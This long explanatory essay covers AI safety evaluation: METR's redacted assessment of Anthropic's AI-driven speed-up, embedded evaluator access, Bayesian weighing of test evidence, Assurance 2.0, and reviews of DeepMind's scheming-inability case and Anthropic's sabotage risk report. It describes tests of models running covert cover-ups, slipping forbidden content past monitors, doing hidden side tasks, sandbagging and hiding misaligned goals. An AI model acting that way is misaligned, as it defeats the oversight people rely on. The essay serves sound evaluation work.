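METR worked on its next assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing, forecasts for future models and interviews with the staff responsible. Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa notes, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. METR did its own analysis of the benchmark scores but relied on Anthropic for the scores.

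Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this conclusion on figures that measure different things.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
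| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Scores since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same index |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | An earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models |
| Informal staff polls | About 12 | How much faster people felt at their own work |

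The index is Anthropic's version of one by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The confidence interval is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The range of 1.3 to 3 describes values that would not have surprised the team and is not a confidence interval. In the polls, staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR gave the result very little weight.

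METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This estimate is the least certain of all. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

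The twofold estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation could speed up progress more.

#### What readers could not see

METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's summary in German, including its statement about the redactions. METR supplied a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. It had trouble even describing some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed.

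Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. A reviewer's judgement matters most when the evidence is this ambiguous. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

The problem is worst for METR's finding about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, so it was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi points out, so readers cannot tell whether METR's reasons for doubt make a bottleneck more or less likely.

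The benchmark trend is better supported by public evidence, though it also depends partly on unreleased models. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that view much harder to defend. A reviewer could reasonably cite the assessment as good evidence that Anthropic has sped up and as a reason to review safeguards more often. The 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks are METR's opinions, and anyone who cites them should say so.

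### The case for publishing the evidence

The assessment failed to meet a standard that one of METR's own staff had set out six weeks before it was published. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

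Cotra is skeptical of the current enthusiasm for "verifying" what AI companies say. A claim can be verified only if someone can say what would make it false, and companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for that. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. So Cotra wants investigators to spend less effort auditing safety cases and more on producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

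Publishing that evidence would have three benefits. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety measures to copy them and see whether they work. They now learn mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward, and attempts at it have proved very difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could also help set standards. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

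The doubt about precision is well founded for loss of control. "Very low" and "low" don't specify a probability, and it is hard to think of an observation short of a disaster that would refute them. The doubt applies less to misuse, where developers sometimes say what would change their minds, as Anthropic did with the ratios it set for its trial with novices. Reviewers can verify a claim like that. If a developer won't make a vaguer claim more precise, reviewers can still investigate the underlying question.

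Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible. In its report on the Hugging Face investigation, METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine", which is not true of the acceleration assessment.

### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, also defended the company's redactions. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had chosen correctly, but said the company was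 still weighing it.

The second reason is serious because competitors can copy a faster way of training models as easily as they can copy the safety measures Cotra wants companies to share. If the evidence explains how to accelerate AI, publishing it could help bring about the danger that the review was meant to assess.

Safety and commercial concerns are both reasons to hide the same information, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, whereas in the 2025 pilot it had examined the redactions and agreed with them.

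The roadmap argument also covers only some kinds of evidence. An example of a monitor missing bad behaviour might help an attacker, but it would hardly help a competitor train models faster. Developers should therefore have to justify each redaction separately, and the four points from the pilot are a reasonable way to judge them.

Some measures would help the public assess the evidence without revealing sensitive methods. A developer can release a summary figure and withhold the method behind it, or publish the details once competitors have caught up and the details are less valuable. It could also show the same confidential evidence to a second review team, which would write down its conclusions before seeing the first team's. If the two teams agreed, readers would have some reason to trust their judgement, and a better one than a longer assurance from the first team that it had been careful.

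### Tiers of access

In October 2026 Anthropic began to offer reviewers different terms. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave up much of that control. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

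- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers and office space, and their access to internal systems is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons,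 is in the first tier. Its review will need Anthropic's approval, although the company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Neither of METR's autumn reviews took place under these terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had started before the announcement and expect future work to follow different rules, and McCandlish described the acceleration assessment as separate from the embedded team. It is unclear whether the new terms would have prevented the November redactions. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can still remove. An explanation of why research has sped up might or might not count as one of those architectural details.

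### Can six people check a laboratory?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom worked on evaluations, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges thought METR could not even record what the company was doing, let alone check it. Anthropic later put the size of the team at six, which makes the objection stronger.

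Anthropic's search for past break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. If six people each read 100 a day for 250 working days, they would get through 150,000, or 0.03% of them. A random sample would tell them more, but finding no incident in 3,000 random transcripts would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% contain one, which could still mean up to about 481,000 transcripts. The team will therefore have to use AI models to do most of the reading, with the errors and conflicts of interest that this brings.

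Six people can still do a lot with a narrower question. Three outsiders learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days on site, and Cotra's idea of an evaluator as an investigator suits a six-person team better than Amodei's comparison with a bank supervisor. But if the team reports no problems, that will provide little evidence about the many places it had no time to look.

More staff would not meet Gyges's other objections, one of which is about METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators may not, for example, own shares in the developer or take funding from it. METR doesn't take cash, but Gyges points out that tokens are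 the main thing AI companies sell. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its October review was critical. But readers who can't see the evidence are trusting people who know the company's employees socially as well as professionally.

The other objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill know that it may not let them back after a harsh report. Ending the arrangement over a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight, beyond the right to publish.

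## Weighing the evidence in a safety case

A reviewer has to combine the evidence, whether public or confidential, into one judgement. Counting the items doesn't work, because ten failed tests may share a single fault. The reviewer needs to judge how far each item should move someone who was unsure, and can work that out with a little probability theory.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance that the invented model M can take over a defended network. M then fails a test of that ability. To interpret the failure, the reviewer needs two estimates: how often models that have the ability fail the test, and how often models that lack it do. Say 20% and 98%. (An incapable model might still get through 2% of the time by luck, or by cheating that the grader misses.)

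In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like M, 100 have the ability, and 20 of those fail. The other 900 lack it, and 882 of them fail. Of the 902 models that fail, 20 have the ability, so M's failure lowers the chance that it has the ability from 10% to about 2.2%.

If the testers instead used poor prompts and tools, so that 60 of the 100 capable models failed, the chance that a model that fails is capable would fall only to 60 in 942, or about 6.4%. A system card could describe both tests in the same words.

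Statisticians call the ratio of the two failure rates the likelihood ratio. It is 98/20, or 4.9, for the good test and 98/60, or 1.6, for the weak one. The reviewer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds. Starting odds of 9 to 1 that M lacks the ability become about 44 to 1 after the good test or 15 to 1 after the weak one.

A pass on the good test changes the reviewer's estimate much more than a failure does. If M had passed, the chance that it is capable would have risen to about 82%, because 80 capable models pass and only 18 incapable ones do.

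The starting estimate also matters. A reviewer who began with a 50% estimate that M has the ability would still be at about 17% after M failed the good test. The reviewer who ends up 97.8% sure that M lacks the ability was already 90% sure before the test, so little of that confidence came from the test. A developer who reports high confidence should say how much of it came from the tests.

### Why a second test with the same flaw adds little

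Suppose M also fails a second test as good as the first. If the two tests are independent, only 4 of the 100 capable models fail both, and the chance that M has the ability drops to about 0.5%. But perhaps capable models fail the first test because the testers' software cuts them off too early, and the second test runs on the same software. If 18 of the 20 capable models that failed the first test also fail the second, the chance drops only from 2.2% to 2.0%.

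After the weak test, the next step matters even more. If evaluators repeat the test with the same poor prompts, 57 of the 60 capable models fail again, which leaves the chance that the model is capable at 6.2%. If an expert steers the model instead, only 12 of the 60 fail again, and the chance falls to 1.4%.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not if the claim were true as well. After a program has passed many tests, another pass is expected, so they would look for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code that doesn't involve running it.

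A shared flaw can also originate in what the tests are based on. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which engineers derive both a program and the answer key for its tests from one specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the answer key may be wrong together. With the example's invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against, before any testing starts, cuts that to 13%. An AI evaluation has a similar weakness if one mistaken idea of how attacks work shapes both the tasks and the grading.

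### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International set out a framework for safety cases. Both specialise in systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear protection software. Their framework keeps the familiar tree of claims with evidence at the bottom, but has stricter requirements for the links between them.

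Each argument step has to be deductive, which means that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. If they only suggest it, a separate side-claim can often supply what is missing. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe because they have dealt with hazards A, B and C, they need a side-claim that there are no other hazards.

A safety case first reports a measured result, such as "M failed 60 of 60 attempts on our range," and then infers a more useful claim from it, such as "M cannot take over defended networks." That inference needs its own justification, which should address construct validity and elicitation.

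To judge how well evidence supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

> log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Using base-10 logarithms, the good test of M scores 0.69 and the weak one 0.21. Evidence that makes no difference scores zero, and the scores of independent items can be added. An older measure, from John Maynard Keynes, compares confidence in the claim before and after the evidence. The good test scores only 0.04 on this measure because the reviewer was already 90% sure. Assessors who distrust precise numbers can answer in words, such as "surprised" for something they would give a 10% chance and "very surprised" for 1%.

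The framework also gives doubts a formal place. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the tree. Once it is specific enough to investigate, it becomes a defeater, for instance "the software stopped M's runs early". While a defeater stands, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. It doesn't count as false, because a broken argument for safety is not an argument for danger. The developer then has three options:

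- refute the defeater, and keep the refutation on file for the next person who has the same worry;
- accept that it is right, and change the argument or the system;
- accept it as a residual doubt, and show that the risk it leaves is negligible or manageable.

Residual doubts can add up. Ten minor warnings from an automated code checker might be tolerable even if a hundred would not be, so someone has to keep count of the doubts. The work is finished when the developer and the reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

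AI developers will struggle to meet a standard this high, as a comparison with aviation shows. A critical failure in an airliner must be rarer than about one per billion flying hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators accept much less testing because engineers understand nearly all of how the design works, which justifies strong confidence in it before testing begins. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an AI safety case has to rely on tests more heavily than aviation ever does.

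### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals. It argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme well enough to cause severe harm while DeepMind used it internally. The argument has two halves:

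1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers worked from published documents for about a day a week each over three months, or roughly four person-months in all. To avoid groupthink, each read the case alone before the group met, and together they found many of the main problems on that first reading. They spent the rest of the time tracing how the model could cause harm, weighing the evidence, and building three counter-cases,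 which are structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

#### An undefined harm

The safety case concludes that the model could not cause "severe harm" but doesn't define the term. Elsewhere DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm it means. Their own definition was a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

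The scope was vague in other ways. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users. In the main diagram, the claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the paper's abstract the model is "almost certainly incapable" of it. The claim in the diagram also covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model, though the argument is only about scheming.

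#### A premise that rests on an analogy

DeepMind's demand for top human-level stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the very best humans to cause such harm undetected. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither. They found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs, which they called an "intuitive analogy".

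They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a powerful system whose ordinary controls failed.

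Whether these examples count depends on what it means to significantly harm humanity, which is left undefined. CrowdStrike's outage exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but DeepMind could reasonably deny that the outage significantly harmed humanity. Knight Capital's loss falls below the threshold. Both were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a damaging change, but not that it would miss a series of deliberate ones. They do shift the burden of proof back to DeepMind, which had offered no examples to support its position.

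#### Moderate support for the narrow claims, weak support for the broad ones

For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks reflect the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (performance), and whether doing badly means that the model lacks the ability in actual use (transfer).

| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate support | Weak support |
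| Performance | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Transfer | Weak support | Weak support |

The evidence therefore moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do DeepMind's tasks. It only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked stealth or awareness that would matter inside a company, and the safety case needs that second claim.

The likelihood ratio explains how one set of failures can do both. A model that was reliably good at these tasks would be unlikely to fail so often, so the failures are evidence that this model was not. But a model that could scheme in real use might still have failed these tests because it was clumsy with the tools, or because it lacked things a workplace would supply, such as a memory that lasts between sessions or documents describing the company's systems. The failures are therefore nearly as likely if the broad claim is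 false as if it is true, as with the weak test of M.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to carry out a cover-up from start to finish, including removing the traces. In the other, it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. A third test also required long-range planning, so a stealthy model that planned badly would fail it too. The remaining two provided little evidence about stealth. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim.

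Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice the same thing, that it could not finish its task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If a model that lacks awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model that has it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by about 86, while three would multiply them by about 3.4.

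The reviewers did not publish numbers like these. They thought any likelihoods they assigned would be highly subjective, and that the real disputes were over what the tests measured. The two who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to look at it from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They still recommend trying it if there is time. That seems right, since a developer that learns its nine tests were effectively one can see what to build next, even though it would learn very little from a verdict of "weak".

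#### DeepMind's own limits, and its response

DeepMind had listed many of the doubts itself:

- A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as hacking, that lets it do harm without alerting anyone.
- It might act too fast for human overseers, or get more chances to do harm than an employee would.
- Staff might oversee AI less closely than people, especially if it produces large amounts of code or if close oversight costs money.
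- The tests might be too hard or too specific to say much about real sabotage.
- Better supporting software, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested could mean that the scores understate the model's ability.
- The human comparison scores came from very few people and were noisy.

DeepMind's candour about these doubts is commendable, and the reviewers thought the case unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release. But they objected that DeepMind concluded the case would hold for the near future without estimating the risk the doubts left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the doubts are unresolved defeaters, so the top claim is unsupported.

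DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply.

There are some good objections to the review of DeepMind's safety case. Rushby notes on a web page about Assurance 2.0 that DeepMind organised its work as a safety case without following any specific method, so some of the faults the reviewers list are departures from a notation that DeepMind never adopted. The reviewers also applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro does cite the case. Bloomfield, a creator of Assurance 2.0, helped to write the review, so its favourable verdict on that framework is not independent.

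None of this justifies generalizing from the tests to real use. The reviewers did not show, or claim to show, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind limited the safety case to that model and its immediate successors within four months, so the case does not cover today's models.

### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

A decision-maker will want to know how confident the developer is in the whole case. One way to calculate this is to give each claim at the bottom a probability and work upwards. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on seven components that formed part of a case that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in that part, they would have had to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be so confident about uncertain future events, and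 a full case has many more components.

Researchers experimented with using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the individual probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the same models can repeat the same mistake.

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their earlier paper withdrawing, for general use, the two formulas behind the 99.3%. Both treat every lower claim as another thing that could go wrong, so confidence always shrinks towards the top of the tree, even when a developer adds a second, independent reason to believe the same thing. Their newer method first asks how the lower claims relate. With the same three claims, at 90%, 85% and 80%, the answers are far apart:

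| How the three claims support the one above | Confidence in the one above |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may depend on one another in any way (worst case) | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| They all remove the same doubts | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same thing | 99.7% |

Multiplying the confidence levels of individual claims is still correct where every claim must hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the example of a promise to take a dangerous system offline within a week. The developer must detect the problem (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and then switch the system off (56%), so the confidence that all three steps will succeed is only about 22%.

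The main criticism of the method comes from a paper written long before it existed, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when working engineers used it. Inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. When Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples, all 12 techniques they examined gave implausible results. In one case, lowering confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Techniques that average confidence can also give a higher result without new evidence. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each raises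 the average to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound. A reviewer would already have rejected a case whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, and if someone applied their formula to it anyway, the result would be 0.009% confidence. They call the splitting example contrived because each of ten small pieces of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign.

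The first answer is convincing. The second relies on assessors to lower their estimates by the right amount, which is the skill that is in doubt. Neither addresses the complaint about missing experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the known counterexamples don't defeat their method, but not that engineers who use it judge safety better. They acknowledge that practitioners in earlier studies had little enthusiasm for numbers.

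The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bloomfield and Rushby themselves write that the absolute values "carry little significance". They want to use numbers to compare arguments and find weak spots. They also show that both verbal and numerical estimates can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, and before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted precise risk figures over engineers' worries about the seals.

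One calculation deserves a place in any review, even with rough inputs. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in ten million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, say the risk is one in a thousand. Then the overall risk is

> 0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Making the claimed risk smaller still would achieve nothing, so the developer should work on the doubts instead.

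### Does anyone understand the case?

A developer could meet every requirement of such a framework and still learn nothing. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could happen to AI safety cases written only after the model is built. They add that the record of other industries is a reason to use safety cases only if AI developers also use those industries' methods.

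Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, similarly thinks that safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They are also sceptical of proposals to review a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The counter-cases in the DeepMind review are more modest arguments, meant to show only that the developer hasn't proved its point.

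Some of the DeepMind reviewers later asked whether the people who approve a model understand its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a good safety case is no longer decent evidence that somebody understands the system, because developers are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent case that no person has thought through.

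They propose two additions. The first explains why the shared understanding is good enough. It must cover how the argument holds together, how it connects to fact, whether it agrees with outside knowledge, and which of its simplifications are false but "true enough" for the decision. Treating a model's ability as either present or absent may be one such simplification. The second is a personal statement in which the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. To support this claim, the decision-maker must be able to explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these, and must list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

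The researchers who designed the method tried it on an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They reused DeepMind's scheming case as a component but withdrew its justification for human oversight. Working through the questions changed both the system's design and the argument for it. However, the researchers played the roles themselves. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who has only been well briefed. A reviewer can try a small version now by asking the executive who will sign the decision which single finding would reverse it.

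## Deciding what to do with evidence that was not properly established

Most files contain something that falls short, such as a test with broken runs, a log of unknown origin or an opinion with no records behind it. A reviewer who finds such an item can:

- exclude it, if nobody can estimate how misleading it is;
- discount it, meaning count it for less, if the reviewer knows roughly how large the fault is and which way it pushes the result;
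- have it repaired, if the developer can supply what is missing before the decision;
- use it only as a reason to look further, if it is specific, would matter if true, and someone can check it;
- narrow the claim, if the evidence is sound but covers less than the developer concluded from it.

If there is time, it is worth trying to repair the evidence first, because excluding or discounting it provides no new information. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth break-in when it scanned the transcripts that its first search had missed.

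METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, gives a more routine example. Anthropic had used an AI scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first found the information about this scan inadequate. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had checked those tasks and found that they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

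If a developer answers such questions only in private, the published report does not improve. METR labels some issues "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that an answer exists but is not in the report. Anthropic also revised the report, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original, so the original faults remain on record.

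METR discounted a result from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 did significantly better on it than earlier models, but Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this result, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments, an adjustment that reviewers can easily forget to make.

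METR also wanted to narrow Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage would stay low for certain future models. METR mostly agreed but asked for an extra condition, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. Adding a condition like this requires no new tests.

A developer should report even the results it excludes, so that readers know it did not exclude bad news. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but said it had no confidence in the results because it had not elicited the model's best performance. METR wanted the report to include the score anyway, and dropped the issue once Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. With such poor elicitation, a low score is almost no evidence of safety, but a high one would have been alarming.

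### How METR grades a risk report

A developer can explain its evidence clearly, reason badly from it and still be right. METR therefore grades each main claim in a risk report separately on:

- adequacy of information: does the developer explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps that it could easily fill?
- analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer realistic about how strong the support is?
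- agreement: does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from elsewhere?

METR (2025) had already used the headings for information and rigour in its review of the pilot report.

METR also grades each fault it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but the key conclusion still holds. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

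The table shows some of METR's grades for claims about Opus 4.6. The last two rows come from METR's updated review on automated research.

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |
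| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| Ruling out full automation of research is enough to call that risk low for now | Not graded | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

In the last two rows, METR doubted a step in the argument but accepted the conclusion. A single overall grade would have hidden this difference.

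The severity labels reflect whether a fault changes the conclusion, which depends on what else the reviewer knows. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information on automated research, and would have called some of the same issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A reader who sees only "significant" may think that the developer's argument was enough to support the conclusion, when the conclusion also depended on evidence from outside the report. Reviewers could avoid this by grading each fault twice, once on the developer's evidence alone and once on everything they know.

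### "Not established" does not mean "false"

METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. Jurkovic and colleagues reached much the same verdict in October on Anthropic's argument about misaligned models. Neither review contradicts itself, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad.

A reviewer who learns that a test was void should return to the estimate they held before the test. In the earlier example, the invented model M failed a good test, which lowered the estimated chance that it could take over a defended network from 10% to 2.2%. If the reviewer then finds out that the test software never worked, the estimate should go back to 10%. The discovery is no reason to think that M is probably dangerous.

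Missing evidence can count against the developer. Courts may let a jury infer that evidence a party destroyed on purpose was unfavourable to that party. Similarly, if a developer refuses to run a cheap test that would settle the matter, the reviewer has some reason to suspect that the result would be unfavourable. The inference is weak if the test is expensive or the developer has another plausible reason for refusing, such as secrecy.

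An unproven claim and a false one often lead to the same immediate decision. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the safeguards stay in place either way. The written finding should still distinguish them, because more testing can establish an unproven claim, whereas a false claim requires a change to the model or its safeguards. A rival could also quote a finding that blurs the two as proof that the model is dangerous.

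### Can weak evidence raise an alarm but not support a finding of safety?

Many of the judgements so far fit the rule that weak evidence can justify an alarm but not a finding of safety. METR raised such an alarm in November, when it said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Lifting safeguards on the grounds that a model was plausibly harmless would be much harder to defend.

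Part of the case for the rule is that wrongly declaring a model safe usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check, and that it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

If reviewers accept weak evidence of safety, developers will submit a lot of it, because asking a few colleagues takes less work than completing 299 clean runs. Accepting weak evidence of danger is less of a problem, since developers rarely want to manufacture evidence against their own products.

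A developer's competitor could pay for a frightening demonstration a week before a launch, and a security company can win customers by announcing that it has broken into a famous laboratory. If an unchecked claim were enough to stop a release, people would make such claims for that purpose.

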